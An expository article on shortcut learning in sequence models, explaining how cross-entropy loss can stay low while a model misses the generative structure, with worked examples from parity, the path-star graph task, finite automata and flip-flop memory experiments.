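# Shortcut learning in large sequence models and the gap between loss and generative structure

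## What a sequence model's loss measures and what it leaves out

A sequence model assigns a probability to each possible next item, given the items before it. The items may be words in a text, moves in a chess game, turns on a taxi route or amino acids in a protein. The model is usually a large neural network whose parameters engineers adjust until it predicts a body of recorded sequences well. The generative process is the mechanism that produced those sequences, such as the rules of chess, a street map or a person's way of deciding. The generative structure consists of the states of that process and the rules by which they change and produce the observed items.

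A model can predict well without having learned the structure of the process that generated its data, because recorded data contain many regularities and some of them hold only by accident of how people collected the data. Researchers have studied whether low prediction error amounts to knowledge of the process in models of puzzles, board games, orbits, human choices and ordinary prose. The question arises because of what the training loss measures and what it leaves out.

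### Loss and entropy

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is a product of next-item predictions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A network that learns only to predict the next item also defines a probability for every sequence, and it can generate sequences by drawing an item, appending it and drawing again.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next item. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. For a single item, the loss is 1 bit if the model gave it probability one half, 2 bits if one quarter, and infinite if zero.

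Suppose that in a context c the true process produces item x with probability p(x|c), while the model assigns it q(x|c). The expected loss in that context is −Σ p log q. Writing q as p × (q/p) splits the logarithm in two:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next item, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the process perfectly. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) of the model from the process. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the two distributions coincide. Averaging over contexts, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives

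loss = entropy of the data + divergence of the model from the true process

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write out this decomposition for language models at each position. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the first term with the loss of the best possible predictor. No amount of data or capacity (the range of functions that a model can fit) can bring a model's loss below this term. The second term is the excess loss.

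A model with zero excess loss predicts the right distribution in every context that occurs in the data, so by the chain rule it also generates whole sequences with the right frequencies. Contexts that never occur have no weight in the average, so the model's predictions there don't affect its loss. A perfect model of one distribution will therefore generally have excess loss on another. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports an example in which image models trained on one photograph collection, YFCC100M, were tested on another, ImageNet. Their loss on ImageNet fell with model size towards a constant, which the paper interprets as the entropy of ImageNet plus the divergence between the two collections.

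A further difficulty with natural data is that nobody knows its entropy, so the loss on a given word does not reveal how much of it is excess. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that finding out would require asking people. Counting how often each word follows each context does not help much either, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the entropy of text from the losses of trained models, which bound it from above, so a language model's excess loss is measured against the losses of other language models. This is one reason so much of the research uses artificial sources, whose entropy researchers can calculate.

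### Ninety-nine coin flips and a parity digit

Suppose a source emits blocks of 100 binary digits. The first 99 are fair coin flips, and the last is a parity digit that makes the number of 1s in the block even. Each flip carries one bit of information, and the parity digit carries none because the flips determine it. The entropy is therefore 99 bits per block, or 0.99 bits per digit.

A model that assigns probability one half to every digit has a loss of exactly 1.00 bit per digit. This is about 1% above the best possible loss, even though the model has missed the only structure in the data. When it generates digits, half of its blocks satisfy the parity rule, which is no better than chance, and ten blocks in a row satisfy it about once in a thousand attempts.

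In the parity example, any 99 digits of a block are independent of one another, so a model that uses 98 or fewer of the flips predicts the parity digit no better than one that uses none. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that a language model can begin to use a token (a word or piece of a word) n steps back only once there is enough training data for the strongest correlation between pairs of tokens at that distance to stand out from sampling noise. Every such correlation is zero in the parity source, so no amount of data would meet this condition.

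Language is an easier case, because its pairwise correlations fade gradually with distance. Cagnetta and colleagues used the rate of this fading, and the rate at which longer contexts reduce entropy, to predict how fast loss falls with more data. The prediction agreed well with networks they trained on TinyStories (short machine-written stories) and on Wikipedia articles. But the same measurements show that long-range structure contributes little to the loss, so a model may miss much of what connects distant parts of a text with only a small increase in loss. On TinyStories, the exponent for context length was about 0.325, which means that doubling the context removes only about a fifth of the remaining uncertainty that more context could remove.

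### How a small excess can hide a large error

The parity digit is an instance of a general bound. If a class of contexts makes up a share w of the data, a model with a total excess loss of ε can have an excess loss as high as ε/w on that class. If ε is 0.01 bits and w is 0.01, the excess loss on the class can reach one bit, which is equivalent to random guessing on a yes-or-no item.

An average also says nothing about how the error is spread. Consider a second model of the parity source. In 99 blocks out of 100 it predicts the parity digit with certainty and is right; in the remaining block it gives the true digit a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, at a cost of 100 bits. Its loss is again exactly 1.00 bits per item. One of the two models knows nothing of parity and the other applies the rule correctly 99% of the time, and the loss cannot separate them. (Whether trained networks end up with equal loss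 and unequal ability is a matter for experiment, and experimenters have looked for it in hidden Markov sources and grammars.)

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, build a theory on this weakness. The KL divergence is the mean of the log ratio between the true probability of a response and the model's probability for it. They propose measuring the tail of that ratio instead, which is how often the model gives a response less than 1/N of its true probability. This quantity, which they call the coverage profile, governs whether a user who draws N answers and keeps the best will find a good one. In a graph reasoning task, the divergence improved steadily through training while coverage could get worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the most useful model.

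Their argument also implies that a model with a bad loss can be useful. Divergence over a whole sequence generally grows with its length, even when the loss per token is modest, but in the same task coverage did not depend on length, and drawing several answers still worked. Suppose an event occurs with a small probability p, and a model is trained on so few examples that the event never appears among them. Maximum-likelihood training, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy on the training data, then gives the event probability zero. The expected loss is infinite, yet the model is wrong only about something that happens with probability p. Chen and colleagues prove that next-item training tends to improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, assuming in the main analysis that the class of models contains the true distribution.

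A model can cover correct sequences well and still generate invalid ones, because the divergence in the loss is asymmetric. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the loss drives a model to give some probability to everything in the training data, without forbidding it to give probability to sequences outside it. The paper fairly counts this as the source of a model's ability to produce valid new text, but it also means that the loss can penalize invalid text very lightly. Suppose that a model reserves 1% of its probability at each step for items that the true process never produces, and is otherwise perfect. This adds only about 0.0145 bits per item to the loss, yet about 63% of the 100-item sequences that the model generates will contain an impossible item. The opposite divergence, with model and data exchanged, would penalize this heavily, but according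 to *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), it assesses no penalty when a generator drops whole kinds of real text.

### Supplied contexts and free generation

The loss is lenient in this way partly because engineers compute it with teacher forcing, giving the model the true earlier items at every step, whatever it would have produced itself. A mistake therefore raises the loss only at the step where it occurs and never enters the context. In free-running generation, the model continues from its own earlier outputs, so a mistake stays in the context and later predictions have to build on it.

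Teacher forcing avoids the slow training of free-running mode, where errors pile up over many steps before the model has learned much. *Flipped Classroom* (2022), a paper on forecasting time series, reports that models converge faster on true inputs. But a model trained this way doesn't receive its own imperfect outputs as inputs until it is used, and the resulting weakness is called exposure bias. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that teacher forcing follows directly from maximum likelihood and the chain rule, and that a model with enough capacity could match the training distribution this way. On that view, exposure bias is a failure of generalisation, by some measure other than likelihood. This seems right, and it implies that exposure bias comes from the excess loss that remains after training, since the two modes would agree if there were none.

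Studies disagree about how much it matters what the loss leaves out. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared how language models continue real text with how they continue text they generated themselves. Continuations of the models' own text were worse, but the damage was limited and did not seem to grow as generation went on. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) defines the bias differently and finds that errors do accumulate. Both may be correct about what they measured. In prose, a slightly odd sentence has many acceptable continuations, so a model can recover. After an illegal move in a game with fixed rules, there may be no correct continuation, so it would be rash to assume that the 2019 result holds for such cases.

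### Different mechanisms with the same predictions

Even a perfect score would not show how a program makes its predictions. A program could predict the parity digit by keeping a single bit and flipping it at every 1, by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd, or, given an absurdly large memory, by looking up the answer in a table of all 2⁹⁹ possible input strings. All three methods give identical predictions and therefore the same loss.

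The programs differ on blocks of 199 flips. The single bit still works if the program can tell where the block ends, and the counter works if it can count past 99, but the table has no entry for a block that long. Testing the programs on more blocks of the old length would not have revealed these differences, so researchers who care about fidelity, meaning how closely a model reproduces the generative structure, need tests other than loss on held-out data. Many of these tests are out-of-distribution, which means they use data from a different distribution than the training data.

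### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the general phenomenon its present name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on training data and on test data from the same distribution, but fails on data from a different distribution, where the intended rule would succeed. In their toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all separate the two classes, so test pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule the network uses. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes.

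Which rule counts as the intended one is, as Geirhos and colleagues admit, in the eye of the beholder. Sequence models with a known generative process are better placed here, because the process itself supplies the standard. For them a shortcut is a rule that predicts well on the data at hand and fails where the true process and the dataset's regularities come apart. (Work on automata also uses the word in a computational sense, for a way of reaching the result of many sequential steps in fewer, and such a shortcut can be exactly correct.)

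When many functions fit the data, a learner's inductive bias, its tendency to choose some kinds of function over others, determines which one it finds. Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts partly to cross-entropy, which in classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works. They argue that larger datasets seldom help because the misleading regularities persist in them.

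The idea of shortcut learning is much older than the name. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a vet and a circus manager, examined the act and correctly found no trickery. More performances of the usual kind would only have strengthened the case that Hans could do arithmetic, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst's findings, published in 1907, showed that the horse had been watching for small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps approached the right number.

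Language researchers had documented shortcut learning before 2020. In natural language inference, a system is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the standard datasets, and their wording was often correlated with the label. They often contradicted a premise by adding "not" or "nobody", and wrote a merely possible hypothesis by adding a purpose. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of one dataset, SNLI, correctly, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. They then rescored three full inference systems on only the examples that this classifier got wrong. The best system's accuracy fell from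 86.5% to 72.7%, which is still far above chance, so the systems were not relying on the artefact alone. The paper already describes models as exploiting "shortcuts" to score well on a benchmark.

Removing such artefacts is harder than finding them. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. The problem also appears in datasets written by language models rather than crowd workers, where classifiers that see only the hypothesis still do well, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the strongest cues for contradiction in SNLI.

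These examples concern classifiers, but a model of the whole input is not necessarily safer, even though it has more to account for than a label. *Generative vs Discriminative* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) compared two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on synthetic tabular data in which a misleading feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network that modelled the whole input had the lower accuracy on its worst group of examples. The paper's text experiments with the language models BERT and GPT-2 found a similar pattern, though those two also differ in architecture and pretraining.

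### Structured models as a yardstick

A structured model has few parameters and takes its form from a hypothesis about the generative process. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and moves between them by a fixed rule as each item arrives. A hidden Markov model also has a list of states, but it moves between them at random, and an observer sees only the items that the states emit with certain probabilities. In the study of human choice, a simple learning rule is a formula with a few adjustable numbers that describes how a person revises the estimated value of an option after each outcome.

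For the parity source, an automaton with 199 states can track the position in the block and the running parity, and it reaches the loss floor of 0.99. The large network scores 1.00, so the comparison shows that the source has structure the network did not use. If the network had also scored 0.99, its score would have been no evidence of anything beyond what the automaton contains, and it would not have shown that the network works like the automaton internally.

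A large network and a structured model are rarely evenly matched in such a comparison. Kasa and colleagues left out one classical statistical method because it has an inherent advantage when the data follow its assumptions exactly. Any structured model whose designer copied its form from the source has the same advantage. A large network that does worse than such a model may have lacked data or training time rather than the capacity to represent the process. With natural data, the hypothesis behind the structured model may also be wrong or only partly right.

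In the coin example, a model without the parity rule can achieve a lower loss than one with it if the coin is biased. If the coin comes up 1 in 60% of flips, the entropy falls to about 0.961 bits per item. A model that has the parity rule but assumes a fair coin has a loss of 0.990, while a model that lacks the rule and assigns 60% to a 1 every time has a loss of about 0.972.

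## Finding a path in a star-shaped graph

A model can fail to learn the one hard step in a task because the easy steps around it use up the training signal. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a small puzzle, now known as the path-star task. The puzzle uses a graph in which several arms of equal length run outward from a central node and never meet. The prompt lists the graph's edges in shuffled order, each with the node nearer the centre first, and then gives the centre and the end of one arm. The model has to write out that arm from the centre to the end.

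Suppose the edges are 6→77, 12→58, 40→25, 12→31, 58→40 and 31→6, and the task is to find the path from the centre, 12, to the end, 77. The answer is 12, 31, 6, 77. The labels are random and change from graph to graph, so a model needs a general method.

One such method works backward from 77. Every node except the centre has exactly one predecessor, so a short program can find the edge that ends at 77, step back to 6, and repeat until it reaches 12. Reversing the list of visited nodes gives the answer. This program is the structured model for the task. It has no parameters to fit, and its loss is zero because the prompt fully determines the answer.

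### How the true prefix supplies the shortcut

Under teacher forcing, the network receives the true earlier nodes whenever it predicts the next one. To predict the node after 31, it only has to find the edge that begins with 31 and copy the other end, which is 6. The edge that begins with 6 then gives 77. These lookups never use the named end of the arm. They fail only at the node after the centre, because several edges begin with the centre node, 12. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the "Clever Hans cheat". Transformers, the networks behind most language models, learn it quickly because they easily learn to find an earlier occurrence of an item and copy what followed it.

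In a graph with five arms of five nodes each, counting the shared centre, the model copies the centre from the prompt, guesses among the centre's five neighbours, and looks up the remaining three nodes. Four of its five predictions are certain and correct, and the guess has a loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The average loss is therefore log₂(5)/5, or about 0.46 bits per node. A model that gave equal probability to each of 100 possible labels would have a loss of 6.64 bits per node, so copying and lookup have removed 93% of it. In free-running generation, the first model always writes out a real arm of the graph, but it is the right arm only one time in five.

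Anyone who knows the task can tell that all 0.46 bits are excess. Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so the same remainder there could be mistaken for ordinary uncertainty.

Bachmann and Nagarajan offer an argument for why the remaining loss does not teach the network the first step. The later nodes of the arm are the intermediate results of the backward search, so they could have taught the network that search one step at a time. Once the lookup predicts them perfectly, they provide no further training signal. The network then has to discover the whole chain of operations from the first node alone, and a chain with one wrong operation does no better than chance. With ten candidate operations at each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 possible chains reduces the loss.

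Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps, but they give no formal proof, and their argument depends on assumptions that the path-star task may not meet. Every step back along an arm is the same operation, and they acknowledge that a network biased toward repeating one operation would have far less to search. Experiments would have to show whether real networks have this bias.

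### The original experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks: GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, a pretrained 36-layer transformer; and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. Each run used 200,000 training graphs of a single shape and test graphs of the same shape. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks fitted their training data but chose the right arm on new graphs about as often as random guessing would. With five arms, they wrote the correct path 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2% of the time, respectively.

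The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large under four kinds of training, in per cent correct. Arm lengths include the centre.

| Graph | Chance | Standard training | Trained on first node only | True prefix hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
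| 10 arms of 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

To check that the networks used the lookup, the experimenters supplied a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre as the first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, all three networks then followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the named node.

The model makes this mistake at the first step, even when the prefix is correct and the test data come from the training distribution. The failure therefore differs from the build-up of small errors during free-running generation. When the experimenters supplied the correct first node, GPT-Mini's accuracy on the rest of the path barely fell, even on paths of length 40.

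In the first remedy, they replaced the true nodes in the input with copies of one dummy symbol, so the lookup had nothing to start from. GPT-2 Large then solved several graph shapes almost perfectly. During training it became accurate on the later nodes before the earlier ones, as one would expect if it was working backwards from the end. But GPT-Mini learned only the smallest graph this way and Mamba learned none, because in most cases the networks could not fit the training data.

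Reversing the path worked much better. All three networks came close to perfect accuracy, except that GPT-Mini and Mamba failed with 20 arms. When the answer runs from the end to the centre, each node has a single predecessor, so the task can be solved by looking up one edge at a time. The success shows that the networks can carry out every step of the backward search when they can write each step down, but not that they can do the search in advance, as the original order requires.

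The column for training on the first node alone matters most for the later dispute. These runs contain no later nodes to look up, yet the network still performed at chance. The first node is therefore hard to learn in isolation, and the lookup does harm by removing the help that the other nodes might have given, not by interfering with an otherwise easy prediction.

Several later methods succeed by training the network to predict more than the next item. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a model trained to predict items from both earlier and later context solves the task reliably. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains the network to predict its own next internal state, and reports close to 100% accuracy on every graph shape tested. Because both methods change the objective, their results don't show whether next-item training could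 work with different data. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) instead changes the data, inserting later nodes of the path into the training text as subgoals. Its models could then solve graphs with two arms of length ten by first generating their own subgoal.

### Is next-token training at fault?

Frydenlund has made the most sustained case against blaming the training objective. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure with two million training graphs per setting and then varied the prompt. When he kept the edges of each arm together and put the question before the graph, a standard model solved every setting from two to five arms in all 11 runs. It solved none of them once the edges were shuffled again. He also proved that a standard left-to-right transformer can represent a solution for shuffled edges, so the difficulty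 lies in learning it.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, went further and changed the supervision. His baseline put the question first and generated new graphs throughout training, up to 100 million examples, to rule out memorisation. The baseline still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes. Each of the following changes made at least some small graphs learnable:

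- hiding part of the true prefix, or replacing it with random nodes
- naming any node of the arm in the prompt during training, where the original task always named the last
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on arms with side branches and testing on plain stars
- training the model at each step to rank all the remaining nodes of the arm in order

Only the last of these replaces the next-token objective. Naming a random node and mixing lengths both leave the one-edge lookup fully available, yet the models still learned the first step. This is a bigger problem for the original account, because it shows that a model can learn the shortcut and the search together.

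Frydenlund argues that the successful changes work because they break the task into smaller versions of itself. If the prompt names the second node after the centre, the network can find the first by taking a single step back. Once it can do that, it needs only one more step when the prompt names the third node, so it never has to find the whole chain at once. In the original task, every problem has the same length. Predicting the later nodes could have served as the smaller problems, but the network can look up each one from the node before it, which the true prefix supplies. Frydenlund calls this adulterated supervision because the extra information in the prefix interferes with learning the task.

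He also doubts that the task is about planning. In one experiment, the model first had to write down which arm end went with each neighbour of the centre. This requires following edges but not choosing between arms, yet only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. Ordinary training could succeed when the only change was to list each arm's edges in order, even if they were interleaved with edges from other arms. Both results suggest that the hard part is reassembling an arm from shuffled edges.

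This is a strong reply to the broad version of the original claim. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that next-token training would also fail at tasks such as writing a story whose twist has to be planned in advance, but they did not test this and listed that gap among their limitations. Ordinary text contains problems of many lengths, so it may include the smaller versions that the puzzle's training data lacks.

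The evidence still supports the narrower claim that next-token training can fail on the distribution it was trained on, even though the network can represent a simple solution. Frydenlund's remedies also stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and in the original setup naming a random node succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. He argues that refuting the claim does not require scaling to larger graphs, which is right if the claim is that next-token training can never learn the task. But without that scaling, his results do not show that varied data are enough for long searches. He leaves open why the network needs the smaller problems.

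Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured the longest chain that networks can discover without smaller problems to learn from. They trained each model on a single arm length to predict only the first node. A small transformer learned the task when the arms had three nodes beyond the centre but failed at four, and adding layers did not help. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's original experiments had four nodes beyond the centre, just past this limit.

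Larger models raised this limit surprisingly little. After fine-tuning (further training on the task), GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five nodes. GPT-5.4 reached seven from examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. The standard for reaching a length was lenient: accuracy had to be detectably above chance for at least one number of arms. Models fine-tuned directly on arms of six or more nodes did no better than chance, but some models fine-tuned on shorter arms beat chance on arms of up to eight. Networks can therefore carry out the search on longer arms than they can learn it from. Models that learned to write out the backward path before answering solved arms of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates.

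### The same graph stored in the weights

In all these experiments the graph is in the prompt. A model can also memorize a graph during training, as a model of taxi routes would have to memorize a street map. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with one very large star whose labels never changed. In some training examples, the model had to name a neighbour of a given node, and these examples covered every edge. In others, it had to produce the path from the centre to the end of a given arm. The test used arms whose full paths the model had never seen.

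With next-token training, Transformers and Mamba now found unseen paths of six to ten steps, and they predicted the first node with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. They could do this even when the path examples contained only the first node, the form of training that had left GPT-2 Large at chance. All the arms had the same length, so the path examples included no shorter searches. The network learns single steps from the edge examples, but under the usual view of memory it would still have to chain up to ten of them unaided.

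In that picture, a network gives each node an arbitrary vector and stores the edges in a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead found that the vectors for the first and last nodes of an arm lay closer together than those for nodes on different arms. A network with this arrangement can find the first node in one step, by comparing the vector of the named end with the vectors of the centre's neighbours. It has no chain to discover, so it avoids the exponential search. The arrangement appeared even when training used only single edges. When the researchers froze the vectors at arbitrary values, the models failed to find paths.

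The result is narrower than the original task in that these models learned the layout of one particular graph, which gives no reason to expect them to solve a new graph from a prompt. For the large graphs, the training data also had to include each edge in both directions. Still, the network recovered structure that no single training example contained. The loss on the edges did not require this structure, because a lookup table fits the edges equally well.

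It is not obvious why training produces the geometric arrangement. On tiny graphs, wide networks could form a lookup table in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100, so training did not simply produce whatever was easiest to find. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a similar tendency in a much simpler two-layer model, and they trace it to cross-entropy training favouring the large-scale patterns of a graph. They leave the explanation for transformers open.

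## Finite automata and one-bit memory

Searching backward along a path repeats one small step many times. A finite automaton is the general form of such a procedure. Its rule for moving between states is a transition function δ, which gives the next state for every pair of state and input symbol, and there are finitely many of each. If qₜ is the state after t inputs and σₜ is the input at step t, then

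qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

The current state of a finite automaton contains everything about the past that can affect later states. The inputs completely determine this state, unlike the state of a hidden Markov model. To test a network on an automaton, researchers give it the inputs and have it predict the state after each one.

The parity automaton has two states, even and odd. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. Starting from even, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 lead to odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even. A recurrent solution keeps one bit and flips it at each 1, so it takes one step per input. A parallel solution counts the 1s up to each position, which gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, and then maps each count to odd or even. Each count can be computed directly from the inputs, so a machine can compute them all at once.

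Recurrent networks suit the first method because they update an internal state with the same weights at every item. The standard example is the LSTM (long short-term memory), from 1997. A transformer instead passes the whole input through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention takes a weighted average over earlier positions. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps it can do, however long the input is.

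### Fewer steps with no loss of accuracy

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2022) works out how few layers a transformer needs to simulate an automaton. It calls a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length. Such a solution gives the correct state for every input of the length it was built for, so "shortcut" here does not imply error. The definition also requires moderate width, because a shallow but very wide network could memorise the answer to every possible input.

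One layer is enough to compute parity. Attention that weights all earlier positions equally gives the proportion of 1s, and the network can recover the count from that proportion. The feedforward part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then maps the count to odd or even.

Liu and colleagues prove that a network can simulate any finite automaton with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Their construction treats each input symbol as a function from states to states. In the parity automaton, 1 swaps the two states and 0 leaves them unchanged. Composing a chain of functions gives the same result however they are grouped, so the network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. An input of 100 symbols takes seven rounds instead of 100 steps.

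The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 shows that automata break down into simple components, much as integers break down into primes. Many automata break down entirely into counters that wrap around, such as parity, and memory units that hold the last value stored. A single transformer layer can simulate either component, so a transformer can simulate these automata with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. An automaton that tracks successive reorderings of five objects does not break down this way. A constant-depth transformer cannot simulate it unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of parallel circuits that theorists generally believe to be different, are the same.

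These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random inputs of length 100. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs at some depth predicted more than 99% of states correctly on new inputs from the same distribution. Harder automata needed more layers. The best run on parity reached 99.8% with two layers, while the best run with five objects first passed 99% at 13. Training was unstable, and the median two-layer run on parity scored 83.0%.

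### Parity with unusual counts

The last step of the parallel solution is its weak point. Unless the network contains a periodic function such as a sine wave, it has to learn separately whether each count is odd or even, and it can learn this only for counts that occur in training. Such a network is exactly right only if it has learned the answer for every possible count, and if it has learned only the common ones, it has a shortcut in the ordinary sense.

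Liu and colleagues tested for this failure by training transformers on inputs of 40 symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Such inputs contain 20 ones on average, and fewer than one in a billion contains 38 or more. The test inputs had the same length, but the probability of a 1 ranged from 5% to 95%. At 95%, the average input contains 38 ones. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as this probability moved away from one half, while an LSTM's accuracy remained perfect.

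Accuracy was worse on test inputs whose number of 1s was less common in training. A network that counts 1s would be expected to fail this way, while one that flips a single bit would have no reason to. But the transformers failed more on low counts than on high ones, although low counts occur near the start of every training input. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network had also learned to associate the count with the position, so a low count late in the input was unfamiliar. Shifting the position labels at random during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts, which supports this explanation. Neither result identifies the computation inside the network, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to have identified it.

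The transformers' accuracy also dropped sharply on inputs longer than those in training, while the LSTM again made no errors. Random position shifts covered every position in the longer tests and reduced the transformers' errors but did not eliminate them, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the problem.

A scratchpad solved both problems. The model writes down the state after each input and reads it back before predicting the next state. Liu and colleagues combined this with a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby items, so that the model would rely on the latest state and input. The transformers then kept perfect accuracy on unusual counts and longer inputs. Transformers can therefore carry out the recurrent rule, although ordinary training did not teach them to. The scratchpad makes the model slower, because it again has to take one step per input.

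### Recalling the last stored bit

Parity depends on every earlier input, but the task in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) depends on only one. The model has to store a single bit, and the task is named after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that does the same thing. Each sequence is a list of instructions, each followed by a 0 or 1. "Write" stores the bit that follows it, "ignore" is followed by a random bit that doesn't matter, and after "read" the model has to produce the bit that was last written. In the sequence write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read, the answer is 0.

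This task looks ideal for a transformer, since attention is designed to retrieve items from earlier in a sequence. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve it. A recurrent network only has to store one bit and pair each instruction with the symbol after it.

The training sequences had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions. Apart from the first and last, 80% of the instructions were "ignore", 10% were "write" and 10% were "read". Every valid sequence could occur in training, but some were very rare. For example, a run of 50 "ignore" instructions followed a given write or read only about once in 70,000 times. A sparse test set raised the proportion of "ignore" to 98%, so such a run followed more than a third of the time. A dense test set lowered the proportion to 10%, so writes and reads came in quick succession. The sparse set contained 353,875 reads and the dense set contained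 345,781.

The transformers ranged from 46,000 to 101 million parameters. The main one had six layers and 19 million parameters, and the experimenters trained it 500 times from different starting points. The final models made no errors on 26,508 reads from the training distribution, apart from a few runs that had not converged. They still answered most reads on the sparse test correctly, but most runs made some errors there, and they also made errors on the dense test. The error rate varied widely between runs, and even between stages of one run whose accuracy on ordinary data looked constant.

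The comparison model was a one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters, about 1/140 as many as the main transformer, trained on a twentieth as many sequences. It predicted every read in both tests correctly in all 100 runs.

Limited memory cannot fully explain the transformers' errors, because the models usually succeeded over long gaps and sometimes failed over short ones. Liu and colleagues describe two other mechanisms. Attention may spread too thinly over a long input, giving the stored bit too little weight, or it may concentrate on the wrong position. They observed the second in a one-layer model trained on sequences of length 500. On an input of length 834, the model attended to the latest write at first, but at later positions its attention drifted entirely onto recent symbols that carried no information about the stored bit.

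They then tried several remedies:

- **Rare sequences in training.** Mixing sparse and dense sequences into the training data worked best by a wide margin. Six of 25 runs then made no detectable error.
- **Scale.** More data from the original distribution and more training steps reduced errors on sparse sequences but increased them on dense ones. The gains were orders of magnitude smaller than those from rare sequences, and larger models were not consistently better.
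- **Regularisation.** Randomly dropping half of the input representation during training cut errors on sparse sequences about a hundredfold. Penalties that pushed the model to concentrate its attention also reduced errors, but sometimes made it attend confidently to the wrong write.

The experimenters trained 10,625 transformers, and no remedy reliably eliminated the errors, though training on the rare sequences came closest. Including them made the training loss sensitive to cases that had barely affected it before, so the transformers improved without any change to their architecture. The LSTM did not need these cases, because its inductive bias already favoured a rule that worked on them.

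Liu and colleagues suggest that similar lapses cause some of the errors that language models make about facts stated in their input. They did not test this directly, but they put the task into English, with Alice switching a light on or off while Bob ate fruit, and gave it to language models of up to 20 billion parameters. Larger models did better, but every model got worse as the sequence grew longer.

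### Which rules extend to longer inputs

Later theory explains much of this pattern. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) study C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Earlier work had guaranteed that transformers can generalise to longer inputs on any task C-RASP can express, and experiments suggested that they usually fail on other tasks. Yang and colleagues identify exactly which finite automata C-RASP can express and give an efficient procedure for checking any particular one.

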